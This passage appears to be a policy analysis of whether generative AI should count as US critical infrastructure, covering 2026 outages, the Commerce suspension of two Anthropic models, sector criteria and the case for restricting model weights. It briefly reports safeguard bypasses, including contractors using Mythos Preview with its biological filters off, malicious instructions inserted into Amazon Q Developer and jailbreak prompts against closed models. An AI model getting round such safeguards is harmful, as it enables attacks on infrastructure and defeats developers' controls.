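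More recent outages are harder to interpret. OpenAI confirmed a global failure on July 25, 2026 that affected both ChatGPT users and developers (Pavithran, *ChatGPT down in UAE*). On September 3, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down for many users at the same time, and some had trouble with Google's Gemini, according to complaints on the tracking site Downdetector (Kapoor, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally*). Chowdhury (2026) also reported disruption at all four services in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT down, millions locked out from the AI chatbot*.

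Nobody has publicly established a common cause for the September 3 outage. The services may have shared a supplier, or people who couldn't use ChatGPT may have switched to its rivals and overloaded them. Wu found that excess demand accounted for 19% of disruptions with a stated cause. If users switching from ChatGPT did overload its rivals, even services on entirely separate equipment could fail together, because each one's users rely on the others as a backup.

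### The order to federal agencies in February 2026

A government can deliberately cut off an AI service and keep it off, whereas an outage usually ends as soon as engineers can fix it. In February 2026, President Trump told US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026).

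The president wanted agencies to stop using the products immediately but gave the Pentagon and others in a similar position six months to phase them out. Some civilian departments moved to alternatives within days. The State Department switched its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model, and the Department of Health and Human Services pointed staff to ChatGPT and Gemini.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order and the Pentagon's designation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. Anthropic could therefore keep working with civilian agencies while the cases continued, but remained excluded from Pentagon contracts.

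The quick changes at civilian departments suggest that they relied little on Claude in particular. They still had other chatbots, so the episode provides almost no evidence about whether they could work without generative AI. The six-month allowance suggests that the military had built Claude more deeply into its systems, which fits press reports that it was central to the campaign in Iran. But officials chose this round number during a dispute, and it may not reflect how long the change required.

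### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's letter of June 12 affected far more people. It led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter reportedly followed a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Someone could have used this method to make the models find unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

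The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license for particular exports. According to Just Security, officials send these letters fairly regularly, often to stop a chip company from supplying a particular Chinese customer. The letters are private and take effect without the public process of writing a regulation. This one was unprecedented in breadth because it covered all foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

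The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for the second concern in the models' reported capabilities, but knows of no precedent for using that rule to require a license for foreigners of every nationality.

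The most disputed point is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that giving someone remote access to software was not an export if they received no technology or source code. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access and would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's authority.

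On June 26, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved that model for a group of US organizations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure." Officials restored access first for people protecting essential services, presumably because a model that can find security flaws is as useful to defenders as to attackers. Utilities outside the United States had no such exemption. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone until July 1, when both models returned after 19 days.

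Customers outside the US lost the models because of a US order in which their own governments had no part. AFP linked the US crackdown to a surge in open-source AI. Open-source models appeal to these customers because the US government cannot disable a copy running on a server abroad.

The suspension is a weak test of dependence, though. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too little time for a hospital or ministry to reorganize around it, and Anthropic's other Claude models remained available, so losing it probably did little harm to society. The legal precedent matters more, because a similar letter could cover a model that institutions had used for two years, and nothing in the June case suggests that they would get more notice.

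### Retired and altered models

Developers routinely withdraw old models, usually to save the cost of running them alongside new ones. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users complained because they had built their work habits around GPT-4o, and others because they liked its personality. OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers, then removed it again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

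Businesses that build software on a model usually get more warning. Anthropic, for instance, promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. That is enough for an office that uses AI to draft emails, but a company that spent months checking how one model summarizes medical records may need longer to check the replacement, because it will make different mistakes even if it is better on average.

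A model can also change while keeping its name. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same 50 programming problems. The share of answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop came from the June version putting extra quotation marks around its code. A programmer could delete the marks in a few seconds, but software that ran GPT-4's answers automatically would have stopped working, even though GPT-4 was still online.

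## Does generative AI meet the official tests for critical infrastructure?

AI outages so far have delayed stock trades and software releases, which few people would call debilitating. The 2001 statute gives no threshold for how bad a disruption has to be. In 2021, after Congress asked for a clearer process, CISA proposed four conditions for creating a new critical infrastructure sector. As Americans for Responsible Innovation summarizes them:

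- The parts of the sector, such as its facilities and networks, serve a shared purpose for the economy, government or society.
- Disrupting the sector would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety.
- Existing laws, policies and agencies do not adequately manage the risks across the sector.
- The sector would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation brings.

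The president or Congress decides whether to add a sector, so meeting the conditions is not enough. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral who testified to a House subcommittee in April, points out that CISA backed space systems as a new sector in 2021, but they still aren't one.

### Two proposals

In an August 2026 report, Americans for Responsible Innovation asks the president to designate the whole AI sector as critical infrastructure. It defines the sector as the organizations, facilities, technologies and industries whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI systems. The definition covers models and their weights, the data centers that run them, the factories that make specialized chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. It also covers power lines and fiber cables if a company built them specifically for AI.

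The group argues that many other sectors depend on a handful of models and that AI is open to unusual attacks, such as poisoning training data and stealing weights. It also argues that a single company cannot defend itself against a hostile state. It wants the president to name a lead agency, identify the most important AI companies and have intelligence agencies share what they know about threats. It wants Congress to set up a task force to audit data centers and to pay for security research.

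American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (June 2026) makes a narrower proposal, which would make AI data centers the 17th sector and leave out models and chip factories. It focuses mainly on "continuity of compute", or keeping the computers running through attacks and accidents. To limit the sector to the largest sites, it uses the threshold from a 2025 executive order on building permits, which covers projects that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand for AI.

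A data center's size is only a rough guide to its importance, though. A huge data center that trains next year's model could close for a month without any current user noticing, while a much smaller one might be answering queries from emergency dispatchers.

### A coherent sector

Generative AI probably meets the first condition, since models, chips and delivery platforms all contribute to one recognizable service. The condition is also easy to meet in practice. Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, an early 2024 critique of the sector system, notes that CISA's profile of the chemicals sector includes perfume and vehicle paint. The commercial facilities sector includes hotels, casinos and the film industry, so a critical sector could include chatbots too.

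The sector's boundary is harder to define. Americans for Responsible Innovation uses a definition that covers every kind of AI, including the fraud detectors that banks have run for years. Many data centers run AI alongside ordinary websites and payment systems. The group suggests that CISA and NIST, the federal standards agency, classify AI systems by capability, use and potential impact, then decide which organizations belong in the sector. Whether AI meets the other conditions depends heavily on where officials set that boundary.

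### Debilitating disruption

The second condition is about losing a whole sector, so CISA's test depends on whether an institution such as a hospital could do its essential work without generative AI. Being able to switch from Claude to ChatGPT gives the hospital some protection if one company fails, but not if both services are gone. The evidence on use and outages suggests that most civilian institutions could still do their essential work, though more slowly. Some military tasks may be an exception.

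The Texas power failures of February 2021 show how debilitating a disruption to older infrastructure can be. According to the Mercatus Center, they lasted only days and killed 246 people by an official estimate. No known AI outage has done comparable harm.

The American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" federal uses of AI, in which AI output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security. This is stronger evidence of dependence than surveys of how often people use AI. But the label also covers older kinds of AI, and the count doesn't show how quickly officials could go back to making those decisions themselves.

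The case for data centers is much stronger. In October 2025, a fault in one Amazon Web Services region disrupted AT&T, Delta Air Lines, Venmo and some global banks. Montgomery told Congress that it lasted less than a day and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars. In March 2026, Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the Middle East, and millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi lost access to transportation, food delivery and financial services. Most of what they lost was ordinary software running in the same kind of data center as AI.

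A sector that includes these data centers could plausibly meet the second condition, but chatbots and weight files would then count as "critical" largely because they were grouped with the data centers. If officials considered only the models and the services built on them, the public evidence would not yet support designation.

Besides outages, Americans for Responsible Innovation is concerned about AI that keeps running after an attacker has tampered with it. In July 2025, someone inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. Tampering can be worse than an outage because users don't know to switch to a fallback. Studies of past outages can't measure this risk. The statute's phrase "incapacity or destruction" fits tampering awkwardly,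 though a system that nobody can trust is arguably incapacitated.

AI can also disrupt other infrastructure. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) mentions recent outages in aviation and banking that reportedly came from hasty fixes for security flaws AI had found. These outages are a reason to manage the effects of AI carefully, but they don't show that airlines or banks would have stopped operating without AI.

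### A gap in governance

The strongest precedents for the third condition are two failed proposals. CISA suggested evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy (the use of biological materials and processes to make products) as possible new sectors, but President Biden's 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure, NSM-22, left the list at the existing 16.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI has a stronger case for becoming a new sector than space systems or the bioeconomy. It says space systems already had regulators and lead agencies, while no authority covers AI's risks on the same scale. Officials thought that the bioeconomy's risks "were not unique enough to merit a new sector", but the group argues that the theft of model weights and the poisoning of training data have no close equivalent elsewhere.

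This answers the objection to the bioeconomy better than the one to space. Senior officials said a separate space sector didn't make sense because space was already so ingrained in "many different sectors". The same is true of AI, and the group's argument for designation relies on it. Montgomery, who still wants a space sector, replies that this entanglement is why one agency should be in charge. Both positions are reasonable, but an advocate who accepts the 2024 decision on space needs to explain why AI is different.

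AI could also fit into an existing sector. Data centers and cloud computing fall partly under information technology and partly under communications. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, said in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the government would one day cover at least the most advanced models, either through a new sector or through one of these two.

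The American Security Project sees this overlap as the problem. Because data centers fall under several sectors, different agencies share responsibility for them and none leads the response to an attack. Federal physical security rules apply to commercial data centers that host government systems, but most private infrastructure operators can use data centers that those rules don't cover. No federal law requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center.

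Officials could close some of these gaps without creating a new sector. Montgomery recommends that Congress make CISA explain where data centers and cloud services fit within the current system. The most recent public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015, so even the companies involved may not know where they fit.

According to GAO, the federal audit office, the lead agency for each existing critical infrastructure sector had to submit an assessment of the sector's AI risks by January 2024. GAO found gaps in the Department of Homeland Security's guidance on identifying risks and judging their severity, and the department agreed to improve it. A Biden executive order had required the assessments, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

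The sector's scope therefore affects the second and third conditions in opposite ways. Including data centers makes it easier to show that a disruption would be debilitating, but harder to show that existing sectors leave a gap. Limiting the sector to models makes the gap clearer, since no existing sector was built around training data or weights, but there is weaker evidence that losing the models would be debilitating.

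### Gains from coordination

Designation would give the AI industry a lead agency, called a sector risk management agency, to study threats, share warnings and help companies respond to attacks. CyberScoop lists other benefits, often free, including security software, incident response and current intelligence about attackers. On its own, an AI company can secure its building, but it can't see intelligence reports about who plans to attack it or warn every hospital that uses its model.

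These gains depend on a capable agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to lead, but the agency lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the Trump administration, according to Smalley (2026) in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*. In 2025 the administration also suspended the council that gave companies legal protection when they discussed weaknesses with officials. Montgomery says industry leaders then canceled meetings and refused to share one working group's findings.

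In September 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, talked about rebuilding the agency. On September 9 he warned that Americans faced serious cyber risks and said that about 250 new employees were waiting for security clearances. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* that, a week later, Andersen said CISA wanted people with broad knowledge of infrastructure who could "pivot from day to day". An agency that is hiring generalists because its resources are limited is poorly placed to build a specialist team for a 17th sector.

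CISA might not get the job anyway. Hayden predicted a turf war, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken larger roles in AI policy. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the White House had left CISA out of public discussions of the new task force. Experts said the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators as a result.

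Andersen has also been moving CISA away from its focus on sectors. In March he said that working relationships should matter more than formal designations in deciding which agency leads, according to CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up*. He wants CISA to concentrate on "crown jewels", the systems whose failure would do the most damage. This returns to the asset-protection approach, which will work only if CISA can avoid compiling another list full of unimportant sites such as petting zoos.

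The Department of Homeland Security's ANCHOR-CI program, introduced in July, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could use it to add OpenAI or Anthropic without waiting for a new sector. Officials could also help companies share information about threats without designating AI as critical infrastructure. In February, CyberScoop reported that Andersen had discussed plans for an AI information-sharing center like those in other industries.

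More information sharing could harm the public. Boguslaw reports, citing unnamed sources, that designation would mainly help companies and law enforcement exchange information about people who criticize AI. Some threats to data centers are real. The American Security Project says that protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment. Officials could share warnings about bombers without collecting files on people who oppose a data center at a town meeting, but neither proposal includes rules to separate the two.

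### Europe and Britain

The European Union's main critical infrastructure law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022, covers 11 sectors. Member states had until July 2026 to identify the organizations in those sectors whose failure would significantly disrupt an essential service. They must consider how many people use the service, how much other sectors depend on it and whether there are alternatives. These criteria are close to the distinction between use and dependence, and they cover substitutes more directly than CISA's conditions do.

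Generative AI is not one of the sectors, but digital infrastructure is, including cloud computing and data centers. Most security duties for these services come from a companion law, the NIS2 Directive. After a significant incident, for example, a company must warn the authorities within 24 hours. NIS2 also lists online search engines under "other critical sectors".

NIS2 doesn't name AI developers. A company that sells access to a model over the internet might count as a cloud provider, but a developer that only publishes model weights would be harder to include because it doesn't run a service that could fail.

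The EU's AI Act regulates AI used inside infrastructure. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's explanatory text describes safety components as systems that protect people or equipment but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Software that monitors water pressure is one example. A chatbot that writes a utility's letters would not qualify. The developer of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks and design it so that people can oversee it, but these duties do not apply yet.

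ChatGPT's search function may come under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which imposes extra duties on search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported an average of about 120 million monthly users for the six months to September 2025, and the European Commission began assessing whether to designate the service under the Act. Designation would require OpenAI to assess risks to society, such as harm to elections, and submit to independent audits, but it would not require OpenAI to keep the service running. The user threshold also does not measure whether people could manage without the service.

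Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, the first addition to its list since space and defense in 2015. The government set up a team to watch for threats and gave operators priority access to help from its security agencies. In November 2025 it introduced a bill to regulate the cybersecurity of data centers of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. The American Security Project's threshold of 100 megawatts would leave out many of the sites the bill covers.

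The EU and Britain both count space as a critical sector, so the US decision to leave it out reflects how the government chose to organize its agencies more than any agreed view of what is critical. But neither the EU nor Britain has made AI models a sector, and both concentrate on data centers.

### Which layer is critical?

Andersen takes a similar view. GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* quotes him as saying that AI is "generated and derived from things that critical infrastructure support and provide". On this view, data centers and communications networks are probably critical, while AI is a capability that depends on them.

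A service can be critical even if it depends on other infrastructure. Drinking water is critical, for example, although water utilities depend on electricity. Whether a service is critical depends on what would stop if people lost it, so it helps to consider separately the loss of the model weights, the running service, and the data centers and their power.

Weights are the easiest to replace after an accident. If a fire destroyed the computers holding a model, the developer could restore the files from a copy in another city. To cause a permanent loss, someone would have to destroy or corrupt every copy. Theft is the greater danger, but it doesn't cause the "incapacity or destruction" that the statute describes, because the owner keeps a working copy. If a thief used the model as a weapon against a power grid, the infrastructure under attack would be the grid.

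People would miss the running service rather than the weights themselves. The service needs weights, computers, network connections and staff, and a government order can also stop it. For now, customers can often switch to another provider or work without AI. If they lose those options, the service itself could become critical, even if its weights are safe.

Data centers and power are much harder to replace. Montgomery says three cloud companies have 63% of the market, and the American Security Project says only about 1% of data center capacity is available. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that most AI data centers have only short-term backup power and that large electrical transformers can take months or years to replace. Its analysis of how other sectors could cause AI outages is mostly about transformers, transmission lines and internet exchange points, although the AI sector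 it proposes also includes models.

A hospital with its own copy of a model could use it during a long blackout only if it also had powered computers to run it on. If officials want to protect the most critical parts of AI, the evidence supports starting with electricity and data centers, many of which would be worth protecting even if nobody used chatbots.

### AI inside existing infrastructure

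A new sector would protect AI companies, but a power company also needs to know what to do if the AI it uses fails. Pendleton and colleagues address this problem in the paper Carnegie published in December. They argue for building in safeguards now, because adding them will be more expensive and less practical once infrastructure relies on AI. They compare AI with the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

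A water utility, for example, might let AI adjust its pumps only within fixed limits that the AI cannot change. If the AI failed or gave strange instructions, the pumps would return to a safe setting and an operator would take over. This works only if the operator has practiced running the pumps by hand. Designating the AI company as critical infrastructure might make a failure less likely, but it would not prepare the operator for one.

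Pendleton and colleagues also note that AI needs power and communications, while the companies that provide them increasingly use AI. This mutual dependence could make recovery harder. If a grid operator relied on AI to restart the grid after a blackout, and the data center running the AI had lost power, the operator couldn't use the AI until the data center had power again. The operator would need a way to restart the grid without AI, or a copy of the AI on local computers with their own generator.

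CISA already gives similar advice about other suppliers. When it launched CI Fortify in May 2026, it told infrastructure operators to plan for a crisis in which they can't rely on telecommunications, the internet or their vendors. The advice isn't binding, but Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) says regulators, insurers and courts may ask whether a company followed it. AI developers are vendors too, so operators can begin this planning before anyone decides whether AI is a critical infrastructure sector.

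The two approaches are compatible. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, told CyberScoop that he expects the government to designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic eventually. But he cautioned against simply adding a sector and telling it to work like the other 16, which he said are "all over the place" in how they function.

### What designation would mean for model weights

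Under US law, designating an industry as critical infrastructure makes an agency responsible for working with that industry and helps the government decide whom to assist first, but it doesn't give officials general control over the companies. Montgomery says designating space as a sector would be "not about regulating the industry", and the Mercatus Center notes that officials built the current system to share information.

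In 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which directs CISA to write a rule requiring certain organizations in the designated sectors to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) warned in February that a lapse in the department's funding would probably delay the final rule. Both US proposals would apply these reporting duties to their new sector.

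Neither proposal would stop a developer from publishing weights. Americans for Responsible Innovation includes weights in its definition of the sector and describes their theft as a major threat, but none of its recommendations limits their release. The American Security Project's recommendations don't mention weights. The European and British designations concern services and facilities and don't limit publication either.

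Designation could still affect weights indirectly. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the lead agency to create security standards for every part of the AI sector, and these could include rules on how developers store unpublished weights. The Mercatus Center warns that Congress might use the existing list of sectors to decide who has to follow a future regulation. If AI were on the list, a law written for power companies could also apply to model developers.

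Even a strict standard for storing model weights would not determine whether developers may release them. A company could tightly secure the weights of its most advanced model while publishing those of a smaller one.

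## Does being essential argue for keeping the weights restricted?

Designating AI as critical infrastructure would not determine whether developers may publish model weights, so restricting them requires a separate argument. Supporters of restriction give four main reasons: spies could steal the weights, developers cannot recall them after publication, attackers can study them, and someone could use a capable model against power grids or hospitals. Only some of these reasons get stronger as more institutions depend on AI.

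### Theft and tampering

The theft argument treats weights like any other valuable asset behind an essential service:

1. Hospitals, government agencies and armed forces depend on certain AI models, or soon will.
2. Hostile states and criminals want to steal the weights of those models.
3. Governments should see that companies guard the assets behind essential services.
4. Therefore, governments should see that developers guard these weights.

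The conclusion is sensible, but the first premise supports it less than it seems to. Stealing the weights doesn't interrupt the hospital's service, so the harm depends on what the stolen model can do. Spies might most want a powerful unreleased model that no hospital has ever used, and its developer would have just as much reason to guard it.

A hospital that depends on a model has more to fear from tampering with its weights than from unauthorized copying. An intruder who can reach the files may be able to alter them, and every hospital using the service would then get answers from a corrupted model. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of policy proposals, counts both unauthorized copying of weights and malicious changes to them as critical safety incidents.

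The best reply to the theft argument is that it applies only to weights that someone means to keep secret, so it gives Meta no reason to withdraw Llama. If the theft of a model would be a disaster, publishing it would often be one too, but the danger would come from what the model can do, whether or not any hospital uses it.

### How well developers guard their weights

The standard reference on protecting weights is a 2024 report for RAND, a research institute with long ties to US national security. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack an AI developer and estimated which attackers could carry out each. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. The report defined five security levels, each designed to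 stop stronger attackers than the one below. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal syndicates, while levels 4 and 5 are meant to resist governments.

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Outsiders could have missed some defenses. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who exploit previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no leading developer could stop them. Anthropic and its critics disagree about the exact level, but neither expects the current defenses to reliably stop a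 determined state.

Better security would slow the companies down. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the newspaper that developers would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do more.

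Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* shows how long this could take. The company aims to complete most of a broad program of security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It still says it cannot promise a specific level of protection against future attackers. AI companies are also recruiting from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

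Even if a model's weights were perfectly protected, there would be other ways to obtain its abilities. One is distillation, in which a company trains another model on the first model's answers, without needing its weights. In September, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI said that Chinese AI companies were doing this to leading American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

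Rivals can also learn how a developer builds its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the earlier work to this know-how and finds 44 ways to attack it. An employee can give away some methods in a short conversation or by leaving them visible on a screen.

Someone who only wants to use a closed model doesn't need its weights either. In an incident that came to light in April 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key for Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, but nobody took any weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for about two weeks the contractors could use Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

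### Flaws that nobody can recall

Suppose 300 hospitals run copies of an open-weight model, and researchers discover that it gives dangerous advice about one combination of drugs. If the model were closed, its developer could correct it on its own servers, and every hospital would have the correction the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it cannot replace the 300 copies and may not know who has them. The more the hospitals depend on the model, the more harm the old copies could do. Supporters of restriction conclude that models behind essential services should stay on their developers' servers.

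Fine-tuning makes corrections harder still. A hospital that has trained its copy on local records would have to repeat that training on the corrected version and test the result. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that even small, well-meant changes can weaken a model's safeguards in ways that standard tests miss. So the hospital can't assume its modified copy will behave like the corrected original.

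The best reply is that central control also makes it possible to change or break a service for everyone who uses it. A developer that can correct drug advice overnight can alter the format of the answers just as quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and a government can force the developer to withdraw a model, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. A hospital with its own copy of the weights can test a correction on its own cases before installing it, and go back to the old version if the new one is worse.

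The recall problem is also less serious for hospitals, because they want the correction. A carmaker can't go to every owner's garage to replace faulty brakes, but it can tell owners to bring their cars in. Similarly, a health ministry could keep a register of which hospitals run which models and set a deadline for installing urgent corrections. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that companies hosting open models for customers know which models they are running, so these companies could help pass on warnings.

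A register would not help when someone prefers the faulty version. If a model's safeguards fail and it helps people write malicious software, criminals will keep the old copy. The inability to recall weights is therefore a stronger argument against publishing models that are dangerous in the wrong hands than against letting hospitals run their own. Dependence makes an uncorrected flaw more harmful, but it also makes a bad central change more harmful, so it doesn't by itself argue for or against restricting the weights.

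### Attackers who study a published model

Supporters of restriction argue that essential services are safer if the weights of the models they run are kept secret. Anyone who downloads a model can test it in private for as long as they like, while someone probing a closed model has to send each attempt to the developer, who may notice the pattern and close the account. If many essential services run the same published model, an attacker who finds a way to mislead one of them may be able to mislead them all.

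But defenders can study a published model too. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay in favor of open release, argues that auditors and regulators can look for hidden failures in an open model before anyone relies on it. Kapoor and colleagues add that some safety and security research requires the weights, and that a closed model's safeguards can make certain experiments impossible.

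Secrecy also has a mixed record of protecting systems. Kapoor and colleagues mention Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws that affected a large share of the world's computers because so many used processors with similar designs. Intel kept its detailed chip designs secret, yet outside researchers found the flaws. Similarly, people keep finding prompts that get around the safeguards of closed AI models.

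Poor security at AI companies further weakens the case for secrecy. A government that steals a closed model's weights can study them in private, while the security staff of a hospital that relies on the model still can't. Secrecy is more useful against criminals who lack the skill to break into OpenAI or Anthropic and would have to probe the model through an account, where they might be detected.

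Even with equal access to the weights, defenders have a harder task than attackers. An attacker needs only one weakness that works, while a defender who finds the same weakness must get every institution to fix its copy of the model, and the slowest may take months. Whether publishing the weights helps defenders overall therefore depends on how quickly they can act on what they learn.

### Attacks on other infrastructure

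The most serious argument for restricting weights concerns power, water and hospitals directly:

1. Some AI models can find flaws in software and help people exploit them.
2. Power companies, water utilities and hospitals run software that contains such flaws.
3. Anyone can download a published model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can take it back.
4. Therefore, developers should not publish a model that would add substantially to the danger of attacks on these services.

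None of the argument's premises is about whether anyone depends on AI. A model that could help a criminal shut down a water plant would be dangerous to publish even if no institution had ever used it. And if half the country's hospitals used a model to write discharge letters, this argument would give no reason to withhold its weights unless the model also gave attackers useful help.

Developers' own decisions fit this pattern. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic limited the release of Mythos in April 2026 because it feared that criminals and hostile states would use such a model to attack banks, power grids, hospitals and water systems. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, an upcoming model that no hospital could have depended on yet, because the company could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release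 stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Marginal risk

The word "substantially" in the conclusion needs a standard of comparison. Kapoor and colleagues propose marginal risk, the extra danger that open models create beyond what closed models and existing technologies already allow. For a single release, it can be written as:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

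The US government also considered marginal risk when it examined open weights in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment of marginal risk into six steps and use the automated search for software flaws as an example. In 2024 they judged the marginal risk of open models for this purpose to be low. Evidence from 2026 changes the assessment at several of these steps.

The claim that "AI could harm infrastructure" is too vague to test, so an assessor starts by naming an attacker and a method, such as a criminal group using an open-weight model to look for unknown flaws in a water utility's software. A government with hundreds of skilled hackers might gain much less from the same model.

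The assessor then asks how great the danger would be without open models. Attackers have long used automated tools to find software flaws. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop with officials and infrastructure companies, says that AI makes attacks easier but is not necessarily a new kind of threat, since capable attackers already target these systems.

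Closed models are now part of that existing danger. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 through August 2026 in which attackers misused Claude. The company thinks AI's ability to write code that exploits flaws gets too much attention, and that the greater danger is that attackers can carry out every stage of an operation faster, against more targets and with fewer resources.

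Companies already layer their security so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, and many pay outsiders who report flaws. Developers of closed models can also block misuse. But Kapoor and colleagues note that a request to find flaws looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a security team, so this advantage over open models is smaller than it sounds.

The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models make a difference. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used one to automate the search for flaws. By April 2026, some researchers were questioning closed models' lead, telling Fortune that smaller, openly available models might already do much of what Mythos could. The magazine cited work by the security company AISLE on several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicized. If the researchers are right, publishing another model of that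 kind would add little danger, but only because models with similar abilities are already publicly available.

The results of such comparisons depend on the task and the baseline. Two models that are equally good at recognizing a flaw in a short piece of code may differ greatly at finding one among millions of lines, which is much harder. And if each of ten releases made successful attacks 2% more common, every release would look harmless compared with the one before, but together they would increase successful attacks by about 22%.

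### Finding flaws and fixing them

The fifth step is to ask how easily people could defend against the added danger. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software, and Frank argues in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that open models help society find and repair flaws faster. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody writes, tests and installs a fix.

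Suppose a utility uses AI to find flaws in its software. The AI finds 100 a month, but the utility's staff and suppliers can fix only 20, so after six months 480 known flaws remain. An attacker with the same model may be able to find many of them, and needs only one that gives useful access. In this case, finding flaws faster helps the attacker more than the utility.

Infrastructure operators can't always speed up repairs. A water utility may have to wait for a quiet period before restarting the computers that control its pumps. A rushed fix can also cause an outage, as reportedly happened in aviation and banking this year. Crichton and colleagues found large differences in resources between operators, so the smallest utilities would probably take longest to catch up.

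OpenAI's policy proposal *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period when AI can give defenders an advantage before powerful attack tools become widely available. Keeping the most capable weights private could extend that period, but the delay would help only if operators used it to fix their software.

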